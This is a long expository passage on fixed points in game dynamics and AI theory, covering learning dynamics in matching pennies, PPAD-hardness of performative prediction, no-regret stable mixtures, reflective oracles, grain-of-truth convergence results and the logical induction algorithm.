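Randomness and memory can also help players find an equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can be almost certain to reach a pure equilibrium (one in which no player randomizes), if the game has one. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) states that no simpler rule can do this in every game with four or more players. But simpler rules can do it in a large share of games with many players, for example if each player sometimes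 repeats their last action and otherwise switches to a best response.

### When players know everything

In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) let the rule depend on all the payoffs. They require that the players' movement be deterministic and continuous, and that players who start at an equilibrium stay there. Their definition of convergence also requires a continuous function, called a Lyapunov function, that decreases over time whenever the players are not at an equilibrium and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. They prove that no rule meets these requirements in a certain two-player game with three actions each, whether time is continuous or discrete.

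The equilibria of this game form a closed loop. If V existed, the players' movement would carry the whole space of strategies into an arbitrarily thin tube around the loop. In continuous time, this movement is a gradual deformation, so the space and the tube would need the same number of holes. But the tube has a hole through the middle and the space of strategies, which is convex, has none, so V cannot exist.

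A simpler example shows why the definition matters. On a disc of radius 1, let every point move straight up at speed 1 − x² − y², which falls to zero at the rim. Every path ends at the rim, and every point of the rim is fixed. But a point that starts just above the bottom of the rim travels to the top, so V would have to be lower at the top than at the bottom, although both belong to the same connected set of fixed points. The theorem therefore excludes a rule under which every path ends at an equilibrium only if the rule also makes the whole set of equilibria stable, so that a small disturbance cannot send the players far from that set.

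The game is also a special case, because tiny changes to its payoffs can break up the loop. In almost every game the equilibria are isolated points, and for these games Milionis and colleagues satisfy their definition with a rule that picks one equilibrium and moves players straight toward it. They extend the impossibility result to approximate equilibria in a non-negligible set of games, but only by assuming that the rule leaves players' strategies unchanged at every approximate equilibrium. Random rules remain possible, since players who jump to random strategies will eventually land near an equilibrium, though this may take exponentially long.

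Moving straight toward an equilibrium is hardly learning, since it requires knowing where the equilibrium is. Biggar and colleagues show that computing even a single such step is as hard as computing the equilibrium. They give an efficient method for finding an equilibrium on a given line in a two-player game. If the direction of one step could be computed efficiently, this method could then find the equilibrium along that line, which would place all of PPAD in P. They conjecture that PPAD would also be in P if any rule with efficiently computable steps always converged, however many steps it took. The conjecture remains open, and they show that one common proof method is unlikely to settle it.

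### A game in which gradient steps spiral outwards

In matching pennies, learning can fail even though the equilibrium is obvious. Let x be the first player's chance of showing heads minus the chance of showing tails, and let y be the same for the second player. The first player's expected payoff is xy and the second's is −xy. The equilibrium is x = y = 0.

Suppose x and y can be any numbers, and both players repeatedly take a gradient step of size 0.1 at the same moment. The first player's payoff rises with x at rate y, and the second's rises with y at rate −x, so the update is

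x → x + 0.1y and y → y − 0.1x

From (1, 0) the players move to (1, −0.1), then (0.99, −0.2), then (0.97, −0.299). The squares of the new coordinates add up to 1.01(x² + y²), because the cross terms cancel, so each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √1.01, or about 1.005. The players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, and after 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far from it as when they started. With smaller steps they spiral outwards more slowly, and in continuous time they go round the same circle forever.

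Whether players move toward or away from a given equilibrium depends on the learning rule as well as the game. If each player instead steps along twice the current gradient minus the previous one, their distance from it shrinks by about 0.5% per step, and after 1,000 steps it is about 160 times smaller.

No-regret learners offer a different kind of convergence. Such a learner's average payoff approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight. Let x and y again lie between −1 and 1, and let x̄ and ȳ be their averages over all rounds. If u is the first player's average payoff and r₁ is that player's average regret, then

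best payoff from a fixed x = |ȳ| ≤ u + r₁

The second player, who wants the first player's payoff to be low, could have held it to −|x̄| with a fixed y. If r₂ is the second player's average regret, then −|x̄| ≥ u − r₂. Subtracting the two inequalities gives

|x̄| + |ȳ| ≤ r₁ + r₂

If both regrets tend to zero, the averages converge to the equilibrium. Gradient steps of size 2/√t in round t, with x and y clipped to [−1, 1], achieve this. By a standard bound that Farina and Perdomo use, r₁ + r₂ is then at most 6/√T after T rounds, or 0.06 after 10,000. Actual play keeps spiralling out to the boundary, so the players may never use their average strategies. Averaging alone isn't enough for convergence. In the earlier version with no limits on x and y, the average after 1,000 fixed steps is about 1.45 times as far from equilibrium as the starting point.

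The same argument works in every two-player zero-sum game. In other games, no-regret play leads only to a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the players' choices may be correlated and no player would gain by committing to one action in advance. Hart and Mas-Colell half-jokingly propose a conservation law under which coordination must be present either in the equilibrium or in the process that leads to it.

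### Retraining just above ρ = 1

A developer who retrains a model on data that the model has changed faces a similar search. Retraining converges when the sensitivity ratio ρ is below 1. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete when ρ is only just above 1.

They start with a simple kind of feedback. Deploying model θ produces a single data point g(θ), and the loss is half the squared distance between the model and the data point. The best fit is then g(θ) itself, or the nearest permitted model. As long as g(θ) is always permitted, the stable models are the fixed points of g, and ρ is the largest factor by which g stretches distances. A developer with this kind of feedback may face any fixed-point problem at all. Given a map F that stretches distances by at most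 a factor K, let

g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λF(θ)

This map moves θ only a fraction λ of the way towards F(θ). It has the same fixed points as F, but its ρ is at most 1 + λK, which approaches 1 as λ shrinks. Its residual is λ times that of F, so to solve the original problem a developer has to find a stable model with correspondingly greater precision.

The problem remains hard even if g is affine. In that case Anagnostides and colleagues use

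g(θ) = θ − λ(Aθ + b)

where A is a matrix, b is a list of constants, and every parameter must lie between 0 and 1. Without these limits, the developer would only have to solve the linear equations Aθ + b = 0, which is easy. With them, a parameter can also come to rest at 0 or 1 because retraining keeps pushing it against the limit. The difficulty is to work out which parameters do so, since each one affects the others.

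The simultaneous gradient step in matching pennies has this form, with λ = 0.1, b = 0 and A equal to a quarter-turn rotation. If a developer's data shifted in this way, ρ would be √1.01 and retraining would spiral outwards, as the players do. With two parameters the stable model is still easy to find, so the spiral alone doesn't explain why the general problem is hard.

Anagnostides and colleagues measure error by how much any permitted model could lower the loss on the current data, using a linear approximation to the loss. For an error of ε, their hardness result applies at ρ up to about 1 + ε/0.0147, which is about 1.007 when ε is 0.0001. They also give an efficient algorithm for ρ up to 1 plus an amount proportional to ε⁴, assuming that the developer can compute each round of retraining exactly.

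They also prove a limit that doesn't rest on assumptions about PPAD. If a developer can learn about the feedback only by choosing a model and seeing what retraining returns, the number of rounds must grow exponentially with the number of parameters for some maps just above ρ = 1. These are worst cases, and on the earlier video platform three rounds were enough because the feedback had the same simple form for every video.

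### How no-regret learning produces a stable mixture

The hardness results concern a single stable model. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo let the developer pick a model at random from several, and people respond to whichever one the developer deploys. The mixture is stable to within ε if no single model has an average loss more than ε below the mixture's on the data that the mixture produces.

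They prove that any no-regret learner yields such a mixture, however people respond. In each round t, the learner deploys a model θₜ, observes a case zₜ from the resulting distribution, and uses the loss on that case to choose the next model. After T rounds, the mixture gives all T models equal weight. Its expected gap is at most the learner's average regret.

The proof has two steps. The first uses a no-regret guarantee, which holds for any sequence of losses, even if an opponent chooses each loss after seeing the model. It therefore holds when the deployed model influences the data, and it implies that no fixed model would have done much better on the observed cases. The second step replaces each observed case with the whole distribution it came from. The learner fixes θₜ before observing zₜ, so the difference this makes in each round has mean zero. Neither step requires similar models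 to produce similar data.

The result extends to several developers whose models affect each other's data, such as competing navigation apps. Earlier convergence results required the square root of the sum of the developers' squared sensitivity ratios to be below 1, so four developers with ρ = 0.5 each would fail the test. But if each developer runs a no-regret learner, their joint history is a stable mixture, in which none would have done much better with a fixed model. As in games, the developers' choices may be correlated.

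### How many deployments a mixture needs

For convex losses, ordinary gradient steps give an error of order 1/√T after T deployments, so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² deployments. With strong convexity, the number falls to about 1/ε, apart from a logarithmic factor. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo reduce it to about d log(1/ε) for a model with d parameters. For ten parameters and an error of 0.001, these formulas give about a million, a thousand and 70 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

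The method comes from a second proof that stable mixtures exist. In this proof, the developer chooses a mixture and a critic names a rival model. The critic's score is the amount by which the rival beats the mixture on the mixture's own data. If the critic goes first, the developer can deploy the rival, and the score is zero. By a minimax theorem, the order of moves doesn't matter if the score is linear in the mixture's probabilities and concave in the rival, as it is when the loss is convex. The developer can therefore go first and still keep the critic's score as close to zero as desired.

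The developer finds the mixture with the algorithm described earlier, which discards rivals after each deployment. After about d log(1/ε) deployments, the remaining region is too small to contain a rival that beats every deployed model by more than ε. The minimax theorem then guarantees that some weighting of the deployed models is stable to within ε, and a computer can find the weights without further deployments.

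Farina and Perdomo prove that hardly any improvement is possible when ε is below roughly 1/d. They construct cases in which each deployment reveals only the height and slope of a hidden convex function at one point, and the average of any stable mixture nearly minimizes that function. Known limits on minimizing convex functions therefore also apply to finding a stable mixture through deployments. For large models and moderate accuracy, gradient steps need fewer deployments because their error bound doesn't depend directly on d. At ε = 0.01, they need on the order of 10,000 deployments.

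However, the guarantees assume a convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have. Without convexity, even an approximately stable mixture may not exist. Suppose the model is a number θ between 0 and 1, the outcome always equals the deployed θ, and the loss is 1 minus the squared difference between model and outcome. Every deployed model then has the maximum loss of 1. On the same outcome, a model fixed at 0 would lower the loss by θ², and one fixed at 1 would lower it by (1 − θ)². These two reductions average at least 1/4 for every θ, so for any mixture, at least one of the two fixed models has an expected loss at least 1/4 lower.

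### What a mixture achieves at a threshold

In the earlier threshold example, where the outcome is 0 if θ exceeds 1/2 and 1 otherwise, plain retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest, does much better. Each model is then the average of all the outcomes so far. Starting from 0, the models are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on. From the third model on, every other one equals 1/2, and the rest approach it from above. Farina and Perdomo's formula for this example has the later models approach 1/2 from below, but models at or below 1/2 would always produce the outcome 1, so the average could not stay near 1/2.

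Now suppose the developer deploys the models 0.50 and 0.51 equally often. The first produces the outcome 1 and has a loss of 0.25, while the second produces the outcome 0 and has a loss of 0.2601, so their average loss is 0.25505. The combined outcomes are split evenly between 1 and 0, so the best fixed rival is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25. The mixture is therefore stable to within about 0.005. Moving the second model closer to 0.50 narrows the gap, but no mixture can close it, because some of the models must be strictly above 1/2.

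In the bank-rescue example, Kakutani's theorem gave an accurate forecast only if the central bank tossed a coin at the threshold. Here the developer randomizes instead, and the threshold can stay sharp. The developer has almost no reason to retrain, since refitting on the combined data would lower the loss by only 0.005. The mixture's loss is also close to the optimal model's 0.25.

But each deployed model's prediction is still off by about 0.5 from the outcome it produces. The definition of stability compares the mixture only with models whose prediction doesn't depend on which model is deployed. An observer who knew which model the developer had deployed could predict the outcome perfectly, because it is 1 when the model predicts 0.50 and 0 when the model predicts 0.51.

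## Agents that predict agents like themselves

To choose a best response, a player has to know what the other players will do. Nash's theorem takes their strategies as given, but an actual agent would have to work them out. Suppose the two players in matching pennies are programs with unlimited computing time, and each has a copy of the other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, every simulation contains a further simulation, and neither program ever shows a coin. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) explains why a better method of prediction wouldn't help. Deterministic programs make definite choices, and no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium in this game, so the two players cannot both predict correctly and respond optimally.

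A single program can cause the same problem. Suppose programs can consult a table that lists what every program will output, 0 or 1. A program that looks up its own entry and outputs the opposite makes the table wrong. Extra computing power doesn't solve this. Even a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any ordinary program eventually stops, cannot in general predict programs that use the oracle.

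If the table lists probabilities instead, an entry between 0 and 1 may be consistent where neither 0 nor 1 is. Kakutani's theorem can then show that a complete table of consistent entries exists. Alignment theorists have used this idea to describe idealized agents that reason about a world containing themselves and equally capable agents.

### Probability in place of truth

Logicians met this problem first. Tarski proved in the 1930s that a consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, the diagonal lemma would produce a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is not true, which is a contradiction.

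Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz (2013), in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, replaced truth with probability. They consider a function P that assigns a probability to every sentence of a language and obeys the usual laws of probability and logic. The language includes a symbol, written Pr here, that is meant to stand for P itself. Their reflection principle states that, for every sentence S and all rational numbers a and b,

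if a < P(S) < b, then P("a < Pr(S) < b") = 1

If P(S) is 0.7, for example, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that Pr(S) lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also to the statement that it lies between 0.6999 and 0.7001.

Let G be a sentence equivalent to "Pr(G) < 0.5". If P(G) were 0.3, P would assign probability 1 to "Pr(G) < 0.5", and therefore to G. If P(G) were 0.7, P would assign probability 0 to G. The only consistent value is 0.5. P then assigns probability 1 to Pr(G) being within any given positive distance of 0.5, but probability 0.5 to Pr(G) being below 0.5. The principle allows this because it guarantees that P is accurate about its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly.

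To prove that such a P exists, the four researchers assign to each P the set of all functions P′ that are certain of the right bounds on P. That is, whenever a < P(S) < b, P′ must give probability 1 to "a < Pr(S) < b". A function that belongs to its own set satisfies the reflection principle. Kakutani's theorem, in a version for infinitely many dimensions, guarantees one for these reasons:

- The set is never empty. One can interpret the symbol Pr as P, and let P′ give probability 1 to every sentence that is true under that interpretation.
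- The set is convex, because a mixture of two functions that are both certain of a statement is certain of it too.
- The graph is closed. If a sequence of functions converges to P, and P(S) lies strictly between a and b, then the later functions in the sequence also put S strictly between a and b. This step would fail if the principle used ≤ instead of <.

The resulting P can still assign probability 1 to a false statement about itself. Let H be equivalent to "Pr(H) < 1". If P(H) were below 1, the reflection principle would require P to assign probability 1 to "Pr(H) < 1", and therefore to H, which is a contradiction. P(H) is therefore 1, so P assigns probability 1 to the false statement "Pr(H) < 1". P also cannot assign probability 1 to the statement that its own probabilities obey the reflection principle. If it did, the same argument would make it assign probability 1 to "Pr(H) = 1" and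 so probability 0 to H, contradicting P(H) = 1. The proof that P exists also gives no method for computing it.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues apply the same idea to programs. A reflective oracle takes a program M and a rational number p, and returns an answer about the probability that M outputs 1:

- If the probability is above p, the answer is 1.
- If the probability is below p, the answer is 0.
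- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

M can toss coins and can query the same oracle, including about itself. One such program queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1, which makes 1 − q equal to 0. If 1 − q were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer 0, which makes 1 − q equal to 1. The only consistent value is therefore q = 1/2. If the threshold is 0.7 instead, the program must output 1 with probability 0.7, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.3.

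In the earlier bank-rescue example, an accurate forecast existed only if the central bank tossed a coin at the threshold. Here the oracle supplies the randomness, and programs can respond arbitrarily abruptly to its answers.

The existence proof represents the oracle as a table Q, which lists the probability that the oracle answers 1 for each M and p. A second table, V, lists a probability that each program will output 1, at each stage of its run. The proof defines a map that takes any pair (Q, V) and returns all pairs (Q′, V′) that meet two requirements. Q′ must follow the three rules above, with V(M) as the probability that M outputs 1. V′ must follow from Q and V by one step of computation. If M's next step tosses a fair coin, V′(M) is the average of V over the two states that could result. If M queries the oracle, the average is weighted by the probabilities in Q. If M halts with output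 1, V′(M) is 1.

The first rule permits a single value except at equality, where it permits every value from 0 to 1, so the set of permitted pairs is convex. The graph is closed for the same reason as before, so Kakutani's theorem gives a pair that the map can return unchanged. The V in this pair agrees with every step of every program, so for any program sure to halt, V(M) is the actual probability that it outputs 1. For a program that runs forever without tossing coins or consulting the oracle, the only requirement is that V stay the same from one step to the next, so V(M) can be any value from 0 to 1.

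### From oracles to Nash equilibrium

An agent with two actions, 0 and 1, can use the oracle to choose between them. Let u(a) be its utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, if it takes action a. The agent writes a program E that simulates the world after each action and outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2

E's average output is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent queries the oracle about E with a threshold of 1/2 and takes the action the answer indicates. The world that E simulates may contain other agents of the same kind, but each makes only one query, so the simulation always finishes.

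Suppose two depositors use this method. Leaving money in the bank is worth 1 if the other depositor does the same and 0 if the other withdraws, while withdrawing is worth 0.6 in either case. The oracle's answers are consistent if they lead both to leave their money in, because 1 is more than 0.6. They are also consistent if they lead both to withdraw, or if they lead each to leave the money in with probability 0.6, which makes the two actions equally good. These are the three Nash equilibria of the game.

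Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle's answers to their queries obey the rules, and for every equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads the agents to it. Agents in matching pennies therefore show heads half the time, although nobody programmed them to randomize. Conversely, if n programs query the oracle only about each other, at most B times each, any equilibrium of a certain game with n(2B + 1) players gives consistent answers to their queries. For the self-defying program, this game has three players. Finding the oracle's answers can therefore be as hard as finding an equilibrium.

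### The grain-of-truth problem

These agents know each other's code, but more realistic agents would have to learn how others behave. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior that gives a weight to each strategy the others might be using. It updates the weights as it observes their actions, and acts optimally given its current beliefs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players of an infinitely repeated game eventually play almost like a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use. This condition is called a grain of truth.

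The prior weight on the true strategy can be small. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) cites a standard bound on the total extra logarithmic loss from not knowing that strategy. If the weight is one in a thousand, the bound is about 10 bits, however long the game lasts.

The hard part is including the right strategies among those each player considers. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein illustrate this in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response to this belief is a strategy of the same form, so both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth.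 If the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be among the strategies they consider.

Adding the missing strategy to the list doesn't solve the problem. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the longer list changes the other player's beliefs and therefore its best response, which may also be missing. The players need a class of strategies that is a fixed point, in the sense that it contains the best responses to beliefs about the class. The class of all computable strategies doesn't qualify, because an agent that learns to predict every computable strategy is not computable.

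Leike and colleagues use the class of all strategies that programs can compute with access to a particular reflective oracle, and they must show that this class contains an optimal Bayesian agent. The first difficulty is that some programs never output an action, and no algorithm can identify them all. The oracle resolves this by answering queries about these programs as if they had definite output probabilities. Another program can find such a probability by repeatedly halving an interval, so ten queries locate it to within 1/1024. Every program therefore defines a complete strategy, and a program with oracle access can combine all these strategies into a weighted prediction.

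The agent then has to pick the better action. A program that can only approximate the value of each action might run forever if the two are tied. With the oracle, it can choose with a single query, as the depositors do, and in a tie either answer is optimal. The optimal agent is therefore in the class, along with every computable strategy.

### What "computable in the limit" means

Leike and colleagues give a search procedure that constructs a reflective oracle in the limit, which the existence proof does not do. At stage k, the procedure has a table of answers to the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It tests the table by running the programs in those queries for k steps and checking that no answer contradicts the outputs so far. If the table passes, the procedure looks for a slightly longer and more precise table that is close to the old one and also passes. If it finds none,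 it backtracks.

Since a reflective oracle exists, its rounded answers always pass, so the search can always continue. Each table has only finitely many extensions, so the procedure revises each part of its chosen path only finitely often, and the path converges to a reflective oracle. This applies the first section's principle that an infinite tree of zeros and ones has an infinite path, and adds a procedure that eventually settles on one. But a user who stops the search cannot tell whether the current answer is close to the final one.

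No procedure could remove this uncertainty. If a program could compute the oracle's answers to within 1/3 in finite time, the self-defying program could compute the answer to its own query instead of asking the oracle, and then do the opposite. Its output would be certain, so the oracle would have to predict it correctly, which contradicts the program doing the opposite of the prediction.

### What the convergence theorems promise

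A grain of truth does not guarantee that agents learn to play well if they don't know which game they are playing. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever and wins two thirds of the rounds. The second always shows heads and wins one third, although it could win every round by anticipating the pattern. Each agent believes that any departure from its routine will very probably lead to zero reward forever. Both give positive weight to the truth, but neither ever discovers it because neither risks departing from its routine. The agent in fixed-point decision theory that published a 90% chance of a bank run forever was stuck in a similar way.

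The remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. This makes the agent explore enough to learn. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents do this in any computable game, then for every ε > 0 the probability that a given agent is within ε of its best response tends to 1. The strategies are computable in the limit.

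The theorem gives no rate of convergence and doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents approach. It also covers only situations that arise, since agents who don't know the game cannot learn what would have happened after moves nobody made. For agents who know the game and each other's strategies, a different theorem gives strategies that are optimal even after such moves.

The 2016 paper also suggested, without proof, that its class satisfied Kalai and Lehrer's original conditions. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They construct a strategy in the class that can serve as a belief about any opponent. For each strategy in the class, it gives every course of play at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other strategy gives it. The constructed strategy's program must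 divide by its own probability of having produced the moves so far, which it finds by querying the oracle about its own code. If each player responds optimally to this belief in a known repeated game, play almost surely becomes and remains close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about future rounds end up showing heads about half the time, without Thompson sampling or any other added exploration.

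Earlier theorems seemed to rule this out. John Nachbar showed that four reasonable conditions on a class of strategies cannot all hold. One condition requires that for every randomizing strategy, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only makes moves the randomizing strategy makes fairly often. Wyeth and colleagues show that their class violates this condition, using a strategy that in round t queries the oracle about the t-th program and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class comes from some program on the list, so it disagrees with this strategy in at least one round.

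Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different obstacle. Rational players randomize only when two actions are exactly tied, and small random changes to the payoffs would almost always break the tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theorem covers only countably many games, so it doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes. They add that the oracle can restore ties because it fills in the missing probabilities of programs that don't halt, which affect the players' beliefs about the value of each action. The equilibrium therefore depends on how the oracle fills in these probabilities, which has nothing to do with the game.

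### Agents that also predict themselves

The agents described so far predict everything except their own actions, which they choose. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that also predict their own actions. They call the agent together with its environment a universe, and represent it as one program that outputs the agent's actions and observations in alternation. Such an agent has beliefs about which universe it is in, and its own actions are part of the evidence.

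An agent may cooperate with a similar agent because it treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. Suppose mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that believes its opponent will make the same choice as itself with probability 0.9 expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. An agent that treats its opponent's choice as independent of its own would always defect. Meulemans and colleagues show that a prior favouring simple universes always makes an agent's actions informative about its environment. For example, a universe that contains two copies of one program has a shorter description than one that contains two unrelated programs.

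These agents need a grain of truth about universes that contain them. Reflective oracles can provide it, but Meulemans and colleagues also propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers queries about a single prediction model, such as whether the model gives the next bit a probability above p. The model is a weighted average over programs that can query the oracle, so the model and the oracle's answers depend on each other. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent oracle exists for every suitable choice of weights, but don't know whether it is unique.

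The new oracle leaves out the probability lost to programs that don't halt, instead of assigning it arbitrarily. In exchange, all agents must share the same prior, and each can make only a limited number of queries per action. They can therefore plan only a finite number of steps ahead, and only approximately.

If the agents plan further ahead and more accurately over time, they converge to what the paper calls a subjective equilibrium, in which each acts nearly optimally given its own beliefs. Those beliefs include how its actions correlate with the others', and they may be wrong about actions it never takes. Convergence can fail if the planning horizon is fixed. Meulemans and colleagues construct a case in which an agent has a grain of truth but never settles on the best response to its own beliefs. The same failure affects Self-AIXI, an earlier idealized agent that predicts its own future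 actions instead of planning them, and this disproves a conjecture about its convergence.

### Who chooses the oracle?

Many reflective oracles exist, and they can give different answers to the same query. For example, a program might ask an oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then output the answer. Depending on the oracle, this program can output 1 always, never or half the time. Oracles can differ even more in their answers about programs that don't halt. Wyeth and colleagues show that for any probability distribution over sequences, a program can compute it using some reflective oracle. Some reflective oracle can therefore be used to determine which programs halt, although those that are computable in the limit cannot.

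The theorems avoid this ambiguity by giving every agent the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues write that the oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about each other. The two depositors never communicate, but a shared oracle ensures that both expect the same equilibrium. If each had a private reflective oracle instead, the first depositor's could describe a world in which both leave their money in and the second's a world in which both withdraw, even though each oracle obeys all the rules. The first depositor would then stay and get 0, because the second would have withdrawn.

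If they play repeatedly, each will notice that its predictions were wrong. But the first might start withdrawing just as the second, having seen money left in the bank, decides to stay. The convergence theorems don't rule this out, because a strategy that relies on one oracle may lie outside the class that another oracle defines. An agent with a private oracle can still learn to predict any computable opponent, since every reflective oracle's class contains all computable strategies, but it has no such guarantee against another agent with its own private oracle.

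Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption that is hard to justify for players in general. They consider it reasonable for one agent's beliefs about itself and its environment, and speculate that it might also suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Two developers could also agree to run the same search for an oracle, with the same query order and the same rule for choosing between tables. They would get the same oracle in the limit, but they would have to coordinate before their agents met.

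## Logical induction and its market prices

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers to a guaranteed precision in finite time, so agents that rely on one are idealizations. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that a computer could run, although far too slowly to be useful. It assigns probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved yet, including claims about its own probabilities, and revises these probabilities every day by finding an approximate fixed point.

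### Uncertainty about mathematics

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then in formal logic every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a claim to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it, so a reasoner who obeys them must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. But someone who hasn't calculated the digit should give the claim a probability of about 10%.

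The usual argument for these laws is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can construct a Dutch book against anyone who hasn't, so avoiding every Dutch book would require knowing every logical fact. Garrabrant and colleagues set a weaker standard, which a reasoner fails only if some efficiently computable strategy for betting against it makes profits that grow without limit while the strategy's possible losses stay bounded.

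### What it means to exploit a market

The definition uses three ingredients:

- A deductive process is a program that adds theorems to a list. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
- A market gives each sentence φ a price between 0 and 1 on each day. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so the price acts as a probability.
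- A trader is a program that chooses sentences each day and gives a formula for how many shares of each to buy, with negative numbers for sales. The formulas can use all prices up to and including today's. An efficient trader writes them down in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

A plausible world assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems listed so far. A trader's holdings have a value in each plausible world. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and plausible worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

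Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem joins the list on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5, and it then gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose it spends $5 on 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 of ψ at 30 cents. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if neither φ nor ψ is ever proved.

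### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process by giving an algorithm with four steps.

First, the algorithm lists the traders. No program can check whether an arbitrary program is efficient, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a time limit that is a polynomial in n. A program that doesn't produce a valid trade within its limit trades nothing that day. Every efficient trader appears on the list, and the trader in position k joins the market on day k.

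Second, the algorithm gives each trader a budget of b dollars and scales down any trade that could exceed it. If a trader has 50 cents left in some plausible world and today's trade could lose $1 there, the algorithm halves the trade. It permanently stops any trader that has used up its budget in some plausible world. The algorithm runs a separate version of each trader for every whole-dollar budget, because the amount a successful strategy needs to risk isn't known in advance.

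Third, the algorithm adds all these versions together into one combined trader:

combined trade = sum over all k and b of 2^(−k−b) × (trader k with budget b)

The sum over infinitely many budgets is computable because budgets above a certain size never restrict the trade. The weights limit the total losses of all versions to $2. If one version makes unlimited profits, its fixed share of the combined trade eventually earns more than those losses, so the combined trader exploits the market too. The algorithm therefore only has to prevent the combined trader from exploiting the market.

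Fourth, the algorithm sets the prices. Let V be a list of possible prices for today, and let T(V)(φ) be the number of shares of φ that the combined trader would buy at those prices. The price-setting map is

fix(V)(φ) = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(V)(φ)))

The map adds to each sentence's price the number of shares the trader would buy, or subtracts the number it would sell, and clips the result to the interval from 0 to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that adding a number of shares to a price is odd, but the map only needs to have the right fixed points. The trader deals in finitely many sentences each day, so the possible price lists for those sentences form a cube, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point if the map is continuous.

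At a fixed point, the trader can buy φ only if its price is 1, because otherwise the map would raise the price. It can sell φ only if the price is 0. A share that costs $1 never pays more than $1, and selling a share for nothing brings in no money. If W(φ) is 1 when φ is true and 0 when it is false, then for every sentence

(W(φ) − V(φ)) × T(V)(φ) ≤ 0

The day's trade therefore cannot make a profit in any world.

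### Continuity and the search for a price

Suppose a trader buys one share when the price is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise. The map sends every price below 0.5 to 1 and every other price to 0, so it has no fixed point, the same problem as in the bank-rescue example. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring traders to build their formulas from prices and fixed numbers using only continuous operations, such as addition, multiplication and taking a maximum. A trader can still approximate a threshold by changing from buying to selling over a narrow range of prices, and the fixed point then lies inside that range.

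The exact fixed point may involve irrational prices, so the algorithm looks for an approximation. It goes through lists of fractions between 0 and 1 and accepts the first one at which the trader could gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever of the traded sentences are true. The search must end, because the trader gains nothing at the exact fixed point and continuity keeps its gains small at nearby fractions. The trader's total gain stays below $1, so the combined trader doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

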